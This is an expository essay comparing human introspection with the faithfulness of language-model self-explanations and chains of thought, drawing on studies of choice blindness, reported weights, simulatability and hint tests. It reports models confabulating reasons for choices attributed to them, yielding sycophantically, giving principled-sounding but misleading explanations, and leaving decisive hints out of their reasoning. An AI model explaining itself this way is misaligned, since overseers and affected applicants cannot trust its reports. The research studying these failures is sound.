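Professionals may not know their own grounds better than shoppers do, even though their decisions are serious and they have to justify them. When an English court adjourns a case, magistrates have to decide whether to release the defendant unconditionally, impose conditions or order custody (Dhami, 2001, *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*). *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (Dhami, 2003) found that a simple rule of thumb predicted bail decisions in two courts better than a complex model based on the principles of due process. The courts were "passing the buck" by relying on what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had decided, and those earlier decisions had no significant relationship to the characteristics of the case.

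The comparison is with the grounds on which courts should decide, not with the reasons individual magistrates gave, so it does not show that any of them confabulated. But a magistrate who told a defendant that the bench had weighed all the facts of his case would probably be describing how courts are supposed to work rather than how the bench had reached its decision.

The finding may not apply to every court. *On the complexity of traffic judges decisions* reports a similar comparison on 639 case files, in which the simple rule did not beat a model that weighed many factors. But it fitted the decisions nearly as well using only a fraction of the information. This makes it risky to infer a person's true grounds from her decisions, because if two very different procedures lead to almost the same verdicts, we cannot tell from the verdicts alone which one the judge followed.

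### Weights in choices and weights in reports

Experiments that plant hidden causes or swap cards can show that people fail to explain their choices correctly, but not how accurate people are when nobody is trying to mislead them. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) measured that accuracy in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, using choices between options that differ in several attributes, such as homes to rent. They estimated from people's choices how much weight each attribute had, asked the same people how much weight they had given it, and compared the two.

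To see how choices reveal weights, suppose that a recruiter chooses between pairs of applicants and that each applicant has a score from 0 to 1 on every attribute. An applicant's value is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its weight:

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Applicant A scores 0.2 for leading a team and 1.0 for warehouse work. Applicant B scores 0.8 and 0.3. If the recruiter gives leadership a weight of 0.8 and warehouse work a weight of 0.4, A is worth 0.16 + 0.40 = 0.56 and B is worth 0.64 + 0.12 = 0.76, so she prefers B. With the two weights exchanged, A would win by 0.88 to 0.56. Her preference for B is therefore evidence for the first pair of weights. After a hundred choices between different applicants, a program can find the weights that fit her decisions best. She then reports how much she thinks each attribute counted, perhaps as follows:

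| Attribute | Weight estimated from her choices | Weight she reports |
|---|---|---|
| Experience of leading a team | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Years in warehouses | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Short commute | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Correct spelling | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A correlation measures how closely the two columns rise and fall together. Both columns have an average of 0.4. One takes each number's distance from that average, multiplies the two distances in each row and adds the products, which gives 0.22. The squared distances add up to 0.24 in the first column and 0.26 in the second. The correlation is then

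*r* = 0.22 / √(0.24 × 0.26) ≈ 0.88

A value of 1 means the patterns of weights match perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. This recruiter overrates the importance of warehouse work but understands her own decisions fairly well.

The real participants did about as well. They made a hundred choices between options with nine attributes each, and the average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the people in the home studies had used only one attribute, which makes an accurate report easy. Without them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to guess the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three predicted a correlation as high as 0.80.

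People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Some people weigh all the attributes, some look only at the most important one, and others count how many attributes favor each option. Between 35% and 47% of participants identified their whole method correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Only 40% had weighed all the attributes, but earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, so they probably mistook some accurate reports for errors.

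The correlation can be high even when the recruiter leaves out an influence that matters to a rejected applicant. Suppose that the applicant's name also affected her choices, with an estimated weight of 0.4, but she reports a weight of 0. Adding this row to the table lowers the correlation only to about 0.72. She would still count as a good judge of her own decisions, although the name influenced her as much as years of warehouse work did. If the researchers had not included the name among the attributes, the correlation would have stayed at 0.88.

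One recent result, from a student thesis, points the other way. Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods with nine attributes and rank the attributes by importance. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that had mattered most in their choices, hardly better than the 11% expected from guessing. But 27 choices are very few for estimating nine weights. Morris and colleagues used a hundred because their simulations showed that measuring one person's weights accurately took a large number. Some of Farber's participants may have identified their top attribute correctly but been counted as wrong because the estimate was inaccurate.

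### Knowledge that an observer lacks

Nisbett and Wilson's theory is compatible with people often reporting their weights correctly, because participants saw the homes' attributes in a table, and size or kitchen quality is a plausible reason to prefer a home. But the theory also implies that an outsider with the same information should estimate the weights equally well. Morris and colleagues tested this by showing each person's choices to an observer and paying the observer for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People therefore seem to know something about their own decisions that observers cannot infer from the choices or from common sense.

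People may know how they made a choice through introspection, or they may rely on other private knowledge, such as a memory of having hated a small flat. Morris and colleagues doubt that this other knowledge accounts for the whole difference, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled the decider in traits such as age and background were no better at guessing. They admit that this evidence is not conclusive.

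It is also uncertain how far the result extends. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, which is close to the condition under which Ericsson and Simon expected good reports. The experiments presented options as tables of nine attributes, but most employers do not lay out résumés that way. Participants also had no motive to hide a prejudice from themselves, whereas evaluators in the hiring studies by Norton, Vandello and Darley may have had one. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves introspective were not reliably more accurate, so a recruiter's confidence in her self-knowledge is a poor reason for others to trust it.

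Nobody knows how often people's everyday explanations are false, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations that would produce errors, Johansson and colleagues used deception to create errors, and Morris and colleagues gave participants unusually good conditions for accuracy. But the experiments suggest which parts of a recruiter's explanation deserve trust. If she compared applicants on a written list of criteria and paid attention to how she did it, she can probably say with fair accuracy that leadership counted for more than spelling. Her account is much less reliable on whether the order of the résumés or the applicant's name affected how good the experience looked to her, and even a sincere denial should carry little weight. A fair comparison would test language models on both kinds of report, since a model that matched people in reporting the weights of listed criteria might still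 be better or worse than they are at disclosing unlisted influences.

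## Experiments on the explanations models give after a decision

Researchers have given language models versions of two tests used on people, the swapped choice and the comparison of reported with actual weights. The best models scored at least as well as people on both, but they took the tests under different conditions, which explain much of their success. The scores are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that machines are no less transparent than people.

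### A choice the model did not make

Developers train AI assistants partly on comparisons, in which someone reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one. Sometimes a language model does this judging instead of a person. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, turned the job into a test of choice blindness. Fifteen models each judged 200 pairs of replies, and in the main version they also gave reasons for each choice. Wu then sent a follow-up message, which differed between conditions:

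- In the blindness condition, Wu wrote "Great, so you preferred Response A" to a model that had chosen B, and asked it to explain.
- The control condition used the same words with the correct letter.
- In the sycophancy condition (sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user), Wu did not misstate the choice but said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider.

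Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false choice in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. People did far worse in Wu's version for human judges. The 50 participants noticed only 9% of 200 swaps, a smaller share than in the original experiment with faces.

This comparison is uneven because the models had a record of their choices and the human participants did not. The model's first answer stayed in the conversation, so it could still read that it had chosen B when Wu told it that it had chosen A. The participants saw only the reply they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice, with no letter and no second reply beside it. A participant with her own handwritten note of her choice would probably have caught most of the swaps too. The result therefore shows that most of these models can check a claim against a transcript, which is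 useful, but we can infer little from it about their self-knowledge.

Wu also ran a version in which the models first answered with only a letter and no reasons. Acceptance of the false choice rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still almost never accepted it. Wu concludes that models detect the swap by shallow text matching rather than by monitoring themselves. This fits DeepSeek-R1, but it is too strong as a general conclusion because most of the models did not get significantly worse. The results from the six robust models are not evidence of self-monitoring either, since those models could still read the letter they had given.

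When a model did accept a choice it had not made, its explanation could look just like a person's confabulation. In a pilot run, DeepSeek-V3 chose reply B and criticised A as unhelpful and repetitive. After Wu attributed the opposite choice to it, it praised A as clear and relevant and complained that B introduced a confusing tangent.

The models accepted suggested choices much more often under pressure. The median acceptance rate was 91.4% among the thirteen models for which Wu ran the sycophancy condition correctly. Accepting a suggestion is not a false report about the past, because people also change their minds when someone disagrees with them. But Wu's message offered only an opinion, with no argument for it. If models adopt suggested reasons as readily as suggested choices, which Wu did not test, a manager could get almost any explanation for a rejection by hinting at it first.

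### Stated weights and actual weights

Plunkett and colleagues matched the human experiments more closely in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They trained language models to choose for fictional characters and then asked the models how they had weighed the options. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau replicated this set-up with newer models and extended it in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026).

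Atkinson and colleagues gave each of 100 characters five random weights between −100 and 100. Gregor Samsa, shopping for a washing machine, might strongly dislike noise and slightly prefer a high price. The value of each machine is a weighted sum like the recruiter's, with every attribute first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They trained the model on pairs of options and the character's choices between them, but never showed it the weights. They then estimated the weights from the model's choices, asked it in separate conversations to state them as numbers, and calculated the correlation between the two lists, which they call faithfulness.

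Atkinson and colleagues' main model was Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. Early in training, its choices already followed the intended weights closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but its faithfulness was only 0.25. Later in training, the correlation had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its weights. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about as well but did not learn to report their weights accurately. Two of them even gave reports that contradicted their choices, and the researchers cannot yet explain why.

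In the experiments by Morris and colleagues, which used essentially the same measure, people's average correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.86, so the model's 0.83 is a good score by human standards. The model's test was harder in one respect, because nobody can guess random weights from common sense, whereas a person who reports that size mattered when she chose a home may only be saying what matters to most people. The model also had to report without seeing its earlier choices.

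In other respects the model's task was easier. It had to report five attributes instead of nine, and the researchers averaged 24 of its reports for each character. It had also been trained on many of the characters' choices, while people reported on their own preferences without training. Atkinson and colleagues chose the settings for this training run from 15 candidates, partly by how faithful the reports were. The score therefore shows what a language model can achieve under favourable conditions, and a company should not expect the same score from the model it uses to read résumés.

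Even without the special training, all but the smallest Qwen model did better than chance at reporting how much weight they had given each attribute. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the models used the same common sense to choose and to report. If so, their reports would fail when something unexpected influenced the choice, which is also when Nisbett and Wilson expect people's reports to fail. Like the human version, the test also cannot detect an influence missing from the list of attributes.

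A report may also be accurate by luck, so Atkinson and colleagues look for what they call grounding, which requires that the report arise from the process it describes. They trained 32 pairs of models on new characters so that both models in a pair chose well but only one reported well. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to choosing and to reporting, and measured how similar the two patterns were on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others, which suggests that the accurate reporters used some of the same mechanisms for both tasks. But the two groups' scores overlap, so a low score cannot prove that a particular model's report is ungrounded.

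### How much an explanation helps to predict

The tests so far ask models about choices in artificial settings. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary explanations by measuring simulatability. In one of its tasks, a model reads a short profile of an employee, answers whether she is likely to leave the company soon, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the profile, the answer, and the profile of another employee who differs in one or two features, such as salary and overtime. It guesses what the first model will answer about this second employee, once without the explanation and once with it.

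If *A*₀ is the share of correct guesses without the explanation and *A*₁ the share with it, the Normalized Simulatability Gain is

*NSG* = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

Suppose the predictor gets 80% right without the explanations and 86% with them. The gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, so *NSG* = 0.06/0.20 = 30%. If the predictor had gone from 60% to 66%, the same 6 points would give only 0.06/0.40 = 15%, because there was more room for improvement. Explanations that lowered accuracy from 80% to 76% would score −20%. Dividing by the room for improvement makes easy and hard cases more comparable, but makes the measure unstable when the predictor is almost always right without the explanations.

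Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including leading ones from the end of 2025, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Self-explanations helped to predict every model, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. They helped most on diagnosing diabetes, where the average gain was 42.8%, and least on moral dilemmas, where it was 6.0%. (The order of answer and explanation varied at random, so some of these explanations came before the answer and could have shaped it.)

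Some of the remaining mistakes come from random variation in a model's answers to the same question, which makes perfect prediction impossible even with a good explanation. Mayne and colleagues ran two of the models repeatedly to measure this effect. Someone who always guessed the model's most frequent answer would have scored 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were 35.6% and 34.9%, so random variation accounts for only part of the shortfall.

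### Explanations written by another model

An explanation could help the predictor by describing what a sensible decider would consider, even if it contained no self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues tested for this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped the predictor more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This held even when the other model was stronger.

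Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. It is some evidence, but the advantage was small. It was largest for the GPT-5 family, where models' own explanations produced a gain of 35.9% and other models' explanations produced 31.7%. Across the five families, another model's explanations produced between 88% and 95% of the gain from a model's own. Most of what the predictor learned from these explanations could therefore come from a model that saw only the decider's question and answer.

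The remaining advantage could arise without any record of how the model decided, because the same parameters produce the answer and the explanation. A model that tends to associate overtime with resignations will probably rely on overtime when predicting and mention it when explaining. Similarly, a recruiter with firm opinions about experience can describe them without remembering a particular résumé. This self-knowledge would still be useful, but it would help least in explaining a decision that was out of character.

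In the experiments by Morris and colleagues, people showed a comparable advantage over observers. But the two advantages were measured in different units, and Mayne and colleagues did not test any human explanations. It is therefore unknown whether a recruiter's four-word explanation would help a predictor more than a model's would.

### Explanations that mislead

Explanations that help on average can still mislead in particular cases. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five of their predictors to the wrong guess. This happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases for the ten models whose rates they list, and the smallest models had the highest rates. The rate was 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7% for GPT-5.2.

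In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation of the same case. Each explanation sounds principled until one compares the model's two decisions, as with the evaluators who praised whichever qualification their favourite had.

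The broader results do not support the conclusion that models mainly conceal social bias, though such cases might suggest it. When models predicted people's income, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the second person differed in education or occupation, but not if the difference was in race, sex or age. Models seem to describe their use of complicated, relevant information less accurately than their use of forbidden information, at least on questions where they have no obvious incentive to hide anything. These average results cannot rule out that a hiring model conceals the influence of a name, because a bias that decides only a few cases would hardly change the average.

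### Reports of relief and secret choices

Other experiments have found that models' self-reports can change while what they are supposed to describe stays the same. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested four leading models from late 2025 by having them submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, each time for a new reason. At each step, the models had to describe their state and rate their strain from 1 to 7. They could also use a tool that did nothing for the task but was described as recommended for "elevated processing strain" and able to restore a neutral state.

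After the models used the tool, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, although none of the study's 200 runs succeeded. In one case Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" to "cautiously optimistic". A neutral tool that reported the system's status produced smaller drops in all four models. The ratings fell just as far when the original tool's reply was neutral, so most of the effect came from the tool's description. Szeider also told the models to ignore such language and report only on the task's progress, but this did not suppress the effect in two of the four.

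This is weaker evidence against self-explanations than the paper's title suggests, because a rating of strain is not a reason for a decision, and nobody knows what the correct rating would have been. Szeider allows that the reports may accurately reflect some internal state that the wording changed, as a patient may really feel less pain after taking a sugar pill. The experiment does show that a supervisor who read "cautiously optimistic" in the log would have been wrong to infer that the work was going better.

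A report can also describe something that never happened. People can think of a number and keep it to themselves, and Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested whether language models do the same. Shkolnikov showed two models ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", and later had them say which one they had chosen.

The text so far determines the model's activations, and the text up to the word "DONE" was identical in every run. If the model had settled on option 7 by that point in one run, it must have done so in all of them. But the later answers were spread across the ten options, because the program picks each token partly at random. Some options may have been more likely than others, but the model had not made a choice in any particular run that it could later report.

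Poor memory did not cause the models' failure. When the prompt told them which option was their secret choice, they gave it about 99.9% of the probability in their later answers. When the program picked an option at random and added it to the conversation, they kept to it in about 99% of cases. They also gave explanations that fitted whichever option had been picked.

A company's rejection letter records a decision that can be explained, but the same randomness can also affect the reasons the model gives. Suppose a model gives "No" a probability of 60% and "Yes" 40% for an applicant. If the program draws "No", the model may cite the two missing years, and if it draws "Yes", it may cite the six years in warehouses. Both considerations may have contributed to the probabilities, but neither explanation would include the random draw that determined the decision. A recruiter might also have decided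 differently on another day, but with a model, the company can find out how often the decision would change by running it a hundred times.

### Rewarding a model for naming what influenced it

Developers could also train models to give better explanations, which requires a way to score explanations automatically. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) does this by changing one thing in a question. In the paper's example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model must say whether he does this to be helpful or to take credit. If the model's answer changes from "to be helpful" to "to take credit" when the sentence says that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, the added word influenced the decision, and a faithful explanation should mention it. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave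 the word out.

Across many questions, one can calculate the correlation between influence and mention. Suppose that the added word changes the answer in 50 of 100 cases. The model mentions it in 40 of these, and also in 10 of the 50 cases where it made no difference. There are then 40 correct mentions, 40 correct omissions and 10 errors of each kind. For such yes-or-no data the correlation is

*φ* = (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 0.6

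A model that always or never mentioned the word would score 0. This makes the measure harder to cheat than one that only counts how often a model mentions an influence.

Cheah and colleagues first trained two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to answer yes or no to whether the added word had changed their answer. The correlation between these responses and the truth rose from close to zero to 0.537 and 0.552. Learning to detect an influence evidently did not make the models disclose it. When they had to explain their decisions in their own words, they still failed to mention the influences and often wrote that the word had not affected them.

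The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs like those a program has rewarded. They rewarded explanations that mentioned the added word if, and only if, it had changed the answer. The correlation between influence and mention rose to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. For another kind of hint, such as a remark that the user's teacher believes the answer is A, they report 0.664 and 0.607. They give the same two figures for the yes-or-no training, which may be a mistake, so the results for single words are safer to rely on.

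The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but barely to new kinds of influence. After training on random words, Llama reached only 0.178 on teachers' opinions, and the other combinations did not show the same effect. A company that trained a model to disclose inserted words would have little reason to expect it to disclose the effect of an applicant's name.

The scoring also has a problem. Cheah and colleagues labelled the influential words before training the model, but training changes the model, so a word that used to change its answer may no longer do so. Some of the improvement may come from decisions that shifted to fit the old labels. The researchers acknowledge this, but are inconsistent about whether the final scores refer to the original model's decisions or the trained model's.

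### Explanations that keep up with a changing model

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that outdated labels may do less damage than one would expect. They asked a model how its answer would change if part of the prompt were missing, such as a hint that the answer is A. To get the correct response, they ran the original model with and without that part. They then trained the model on these responses while penalising it for departing from its original behaviour on the questions themselves.

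The trained model's behaviour shifted a little anyway, so some of the training labels no longer described it correctly. For example, the original model might have dropped answer A without the hint, while the trained model chose B with or without it. Where the two models differed, the trained model's explanations matched its own new behaviour in 79% of cases with hints, even though it had been trained to describe the original model's behaviour. The figure was 82% for moral judgments on Reddit stories and 63% for refusals of requests. Guo and colleagues call this tendency introspective coupling.

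The effect depended on the penalty. Without it, the model's behaviour moved further from the original model's, and its explanations described the original model better than the current one. Guo and colleagues propose that the effect requires the labels to stay roughly true of the model during training. When they directly controlled the share of true labels, the effect appeared at 70% or above and collapsed at 60% or below. The proposal is probably incomplete, because an experiment with different learning rates did not fit it.

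More surprisingly, the effect persisted when all the labels came from Llama-3.1-8B, whose correct responses matched those of the original Qwen model on only 53% of questions. The trained Qwen model still described itself more accurately than it described Llama, although its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%. Guo and colleagues also taught a model to answer nonsense questions that it could not have seen before. Without any training in explaining such answers, the model correctly described the effect of hints for 90.5% of the questions.

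To find out why, Guo and colleagues copied activations from one prompt into another and measured the effect on the model's answers and explanations. Changes that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model they had trained without the penalty. Together with the results of Atkinson and colleagues, this is fairly good evidence that training can make a model's reports depend on the process that produces its decisions. Both teams used narrow tasks and models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

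For the rejected applicant, the main limitation is that the question already identifies the possible influence. A company that suspected the applicant's name had affected the decision could ask such a model whether it would have decided differently without the name, but deleting the name and running the model again would answer the question more reliably. A trained explanation is more valuable when nobody can repeat the decision or nobody has guessed what to delete. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single kind of influence, so their results do not show that a model would mention an influence nobody had asked about.

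### The objection to tests that change the input

Many of these studies test an explanation by changing the input and observing what the model does. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that such tests do not suit the self-explanations of language models. Researchers who use these tests assume that a model makes the same decision when it reasons in the same way, but language models can give different answers to identical prompts. They also assume that similar inputs lead to similar decisions, but removing a comma can change a model's answer. Finally, they assume that each part of the input contributes separately, but a model may ignore the text and answer from general knowledge.

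The point about randomness is correct, but researchers can manage the problem by running the model repeatedly, as Mayne and colleagues did to calculate their ceilings, or by switching off the random choice of tokens. Randomness does mean that a single changed answer is not enough to reject an explanation.

Sensitivity to trivial changes is a more serious problem for Cheah and colleagues, who insert words into sentences. If almost any insertion would have changed the answer, it is misleading to call the word "secretly" the reason. Researchers can check this by inserting other words in the same place. But if a comma does tip the decision, the explanation "too little relevant experience" leaves out that the case was close enough for punctuation to settle it, which the applicant would like to know. The test has then found a fault in the explanation, or at least a serious omission.

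The assumption that features contribute separately causes the most trouble, because a decision can have more than one sufficient reason. Suppose the company rejects anyone with less than three years' experience and anyone without a forklift licence, and the applicant lacks both. Adding two years of experience would not change the result, so a test that changes one feature at a time would wrongly indicate that experience was not a reason. Changing two features at once, as Mayne and colleagues sometimes do, reduces this problem but does not remove it. They also take their altered cases from real data, which addresses the concern of Herrewijnen and colleagues that artificial inputs can be so unnatural that they cause odd behaviour.

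The objection therefore justifies caution about judging individual explanations, but it has less force against a rate measured by changing inputs across thousands of cases, with suitable controls. Herrewijnen and colleagues also don't discuss simulatability, which is whether an explanation helps a predictor guess what the model will do. A predictor who guesses better after reading an explanation has learned something about the model's behaviour, whatever one assumes about how the model reasons.

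Rejecting these tests altogether would also mean rejecting most of the evidence about people. Nisbett and Wilson used the same method, and Smith and Miller raised much the same objection to it. People are also inconsistent and sensitive to wording. The method suits language models better than recruiters, because experimenters can give a model the same résumé twice with no memory carried over from the first trial.

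## Tests of the reasoning models write before they answer

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so unlike a self-explanation, it can help shape the decision. Suppose a model writes "three years required, one year as team leader, two short" about the applicant and then outputs "No". The model computed "No" from input that included the words about the missing years, so those words may have helped cause the rejection.

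Researchers can test whether a model's written steps affect its answer by changing those steps. Lanham and colleagues did this in *Measuring faithfulness in chain of thought reasoning* (2023). In their illustration, a model calculates 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 and writes 120. The researchers replace the 120 with 100 and ask for the final answer. A model that relies on its written steps will answer 100, while one that reached the result another way will still answer 120. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the influence of the text in these tests varied substantially from task to task.

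Even reasoning that affects the answer can leave out something that affected it more. Before a model writes each word, it does a long computation that never appears in the text, and the whole prompt stays available to it throughout. The applicant's name could therefore affect the answer directly, or affect which of the applicant's qualities the model writes about. A model may have to write down the intermediate results of a long calculation to finish it, but it doesn't need to write down a name. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly argues that reasoning models have little need to repeat a hint in a test question, because they often answer in under 500 tokens and are unlikely to lose track of the hint.

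### How the hint test works

The most common test for such omissions plants an influence in the prompt and looks for it in the reasoning:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer moved to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought in these cases acknowledge the hint.

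Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, first without a hint and then with one. With the hint, it switches to the hinted option on 260 questions, and it acknowledges the hint in its reasoning on 80 of those. The raw score is 80/260, or about 31%. But models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason, and some of these changes will land on the hinted option by chance. Their number can be estimated from the two options that were neither the original answer nor the hinted one. If the model switched to one of those two on 120 questions, chance produced an average of 60 switches per option, so probably about 60 of the 260 switches to the hinted option were also due to chance.

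Let *M* be the number of acknowledgements, *H* the moves to the hinted option, *O* the moves to other options and *n* the number of options. Then

corrected score = *M* / (*H* − *O*/(*n* − 2)) = 80 / (260 − 120/2) = 40%

The correction assumes that a model that changes its answer by chance is equally likely to switch to any of the other options. This fails when the hint points to the correct answer, because a model that got a question wrong and tries again is more likely to choose the correct option than another wrong one. *CRoS* (2026) limits the problem by using only questions that the model gets right without a hint, giving hints that point to wrong answers, and leaving the questions open-ended so that the model is unlikely to match the hint by chance.

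### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. As Young describes it, they biased the prompts, for example by arranging the answers to sample questions in a pattern or by attributing an answer to an expert. These cues changed the models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks but were not mentioned in the models' reasoning.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the hint, it mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, according to both Young and Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Newer models have since superseded these two.

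Young repeated the test on twelve reasoning models, several of which came out between late 2025 and early 2026. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rates ran from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size explained very little of the difference. The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

| What the hint told the model | Cases in which it changed the answer | Share acknowledged |
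|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the prompt list this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone found this option in the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

These figures are not evidence of progress since 2025, because Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, the model for which Chen and colleagues had found 39%. Young suggests that the newer study used more explicit hints, that its judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the developer may have updated the model.

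The choice of judge alone can change the score substantially. Young's main judge was a language model that had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. A different procedure, which searched for key words before consulting other models, raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6% on the same cases, and the rate for the professor's opinion from 53.9% to 97.3%. Apparently, nearly all the chains of thought mentioned the professor, but in almost half of the cases the main judge did not find that the reasoning relied on him. A model might write that the professor favours C, work through the question, and settle on C without acknowledging that the professor's view made the difference. A reader of that reasoning would still know to ask whether the professor's view influenced the answer.

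People who see only the final answer learn much less. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in the final answer in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young infers that models systematically suppress the information. The data don't support this, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning regardless of content. Still, a company that sent applicants only the final answer would be withholding the hint from them.

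The outlook is worse for more recent systems. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems, and to rely on their reasoning to do so, are weakening.

### What silence about a hint proves

In a paper at the 2026 ACL conference on language processing, Zaman and Srivastava tested their objection that an omission alone does not prove unfaithfulness. They first reproduced the usual result in three small models, where at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the hint that had changed the answer. They then applied two other tests to the chains of thought that omitted the hint.

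In one test, researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. If it did, the text had contributed to the answer. In many of the settings, more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful texts had contributed, and up to 60% had for one small model when black squares marked the hinted option. In a larger model, the figure reached 72%. In the other test, they trained the model to forget a single step of its reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the testable texts contained a step that affected the answer.

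These results show that a chain of thought can affect the answer without mentioning the hint, but not that it reveals what decided the answer. The forgetting test also covers only cases in which the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning.

In a further experiment, Zaman and Srivastava measured how much of the hint's effect passed through the written reasoning. Suppose a model gives the hinted option a probability of 10% when it has the plain question and its original reasoning. The researchers keep the plain question but substitute reasoning that the model wrote after seeing the hint, using only texts that do not mention the hint. If the probability rises to 45%, the substituted reasoning alone accounts for 35 points of the effect. They also do the reverse, adding the hint to the question but keeping the original reasoning. If the probability then rises to 30%, the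 hint has a 20-point effect that does not pass through the reasoning.

A measurable part of the professor's opinion's effect on the answer came through the written reasoning in all three small models on all three sets of questions. When tags gave away the answer, more of their effect generally bypassed the reasoning. So, at least with the professor's opinion, the reasoning influenced the answer rather than just justifying a decision the model had already made.

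A recruiter who dislikes an applicant's name might therefore write harsher notes about the applicant's experience, then reject the applicant because of those notes. The notes would be a real cause of the rejection, and the applicant might have got an interview without them, but they would still conceal the influence of the name. Zaman and Srivastava are right that the hint test cannot measure every aspect of faithfulness, but it is the more useful test for an applicant who wants to know what decided the case.

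Another weakness is that they used a language model to judge whether a text mentioned the hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Their conclusions held when they repeated the two tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words. The earlier finding that repeated attempts often bring out a mention of the professor depends on the same judge, so its exact figures are less reliable.

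### Correct answers from flawed reasoning

A company that trusts a model's reasoning because its decisions usually turn out well could miss errors in that reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 237 solutions to hard physics questions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 contained a false step.

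Most of the false steps did little harm. Eight were in attempts that the model abandoned or repaired, seven concerned side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation that did not affect the answer. The argument for the correct answer failed in only two cases. In one, the question was which property of a violin changes when the player fits a mute to the bridge, and in which direction. The model argued that the amplitude of a vibration falls, although the question was about its frequency. The frequency happens to fall as well, so the answer was correct.

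A model can rely on a false step, so these errors are not evidence of unfaithfulness. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent relationship between its measures of unfaithfulness and whether answers were correct. But it found that unfaithfulness at the answer itself rose with the model's uncertainty, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. If the same is true of hiring, the written reasoning will be least reliable for applicants who narrowly miss an interview.

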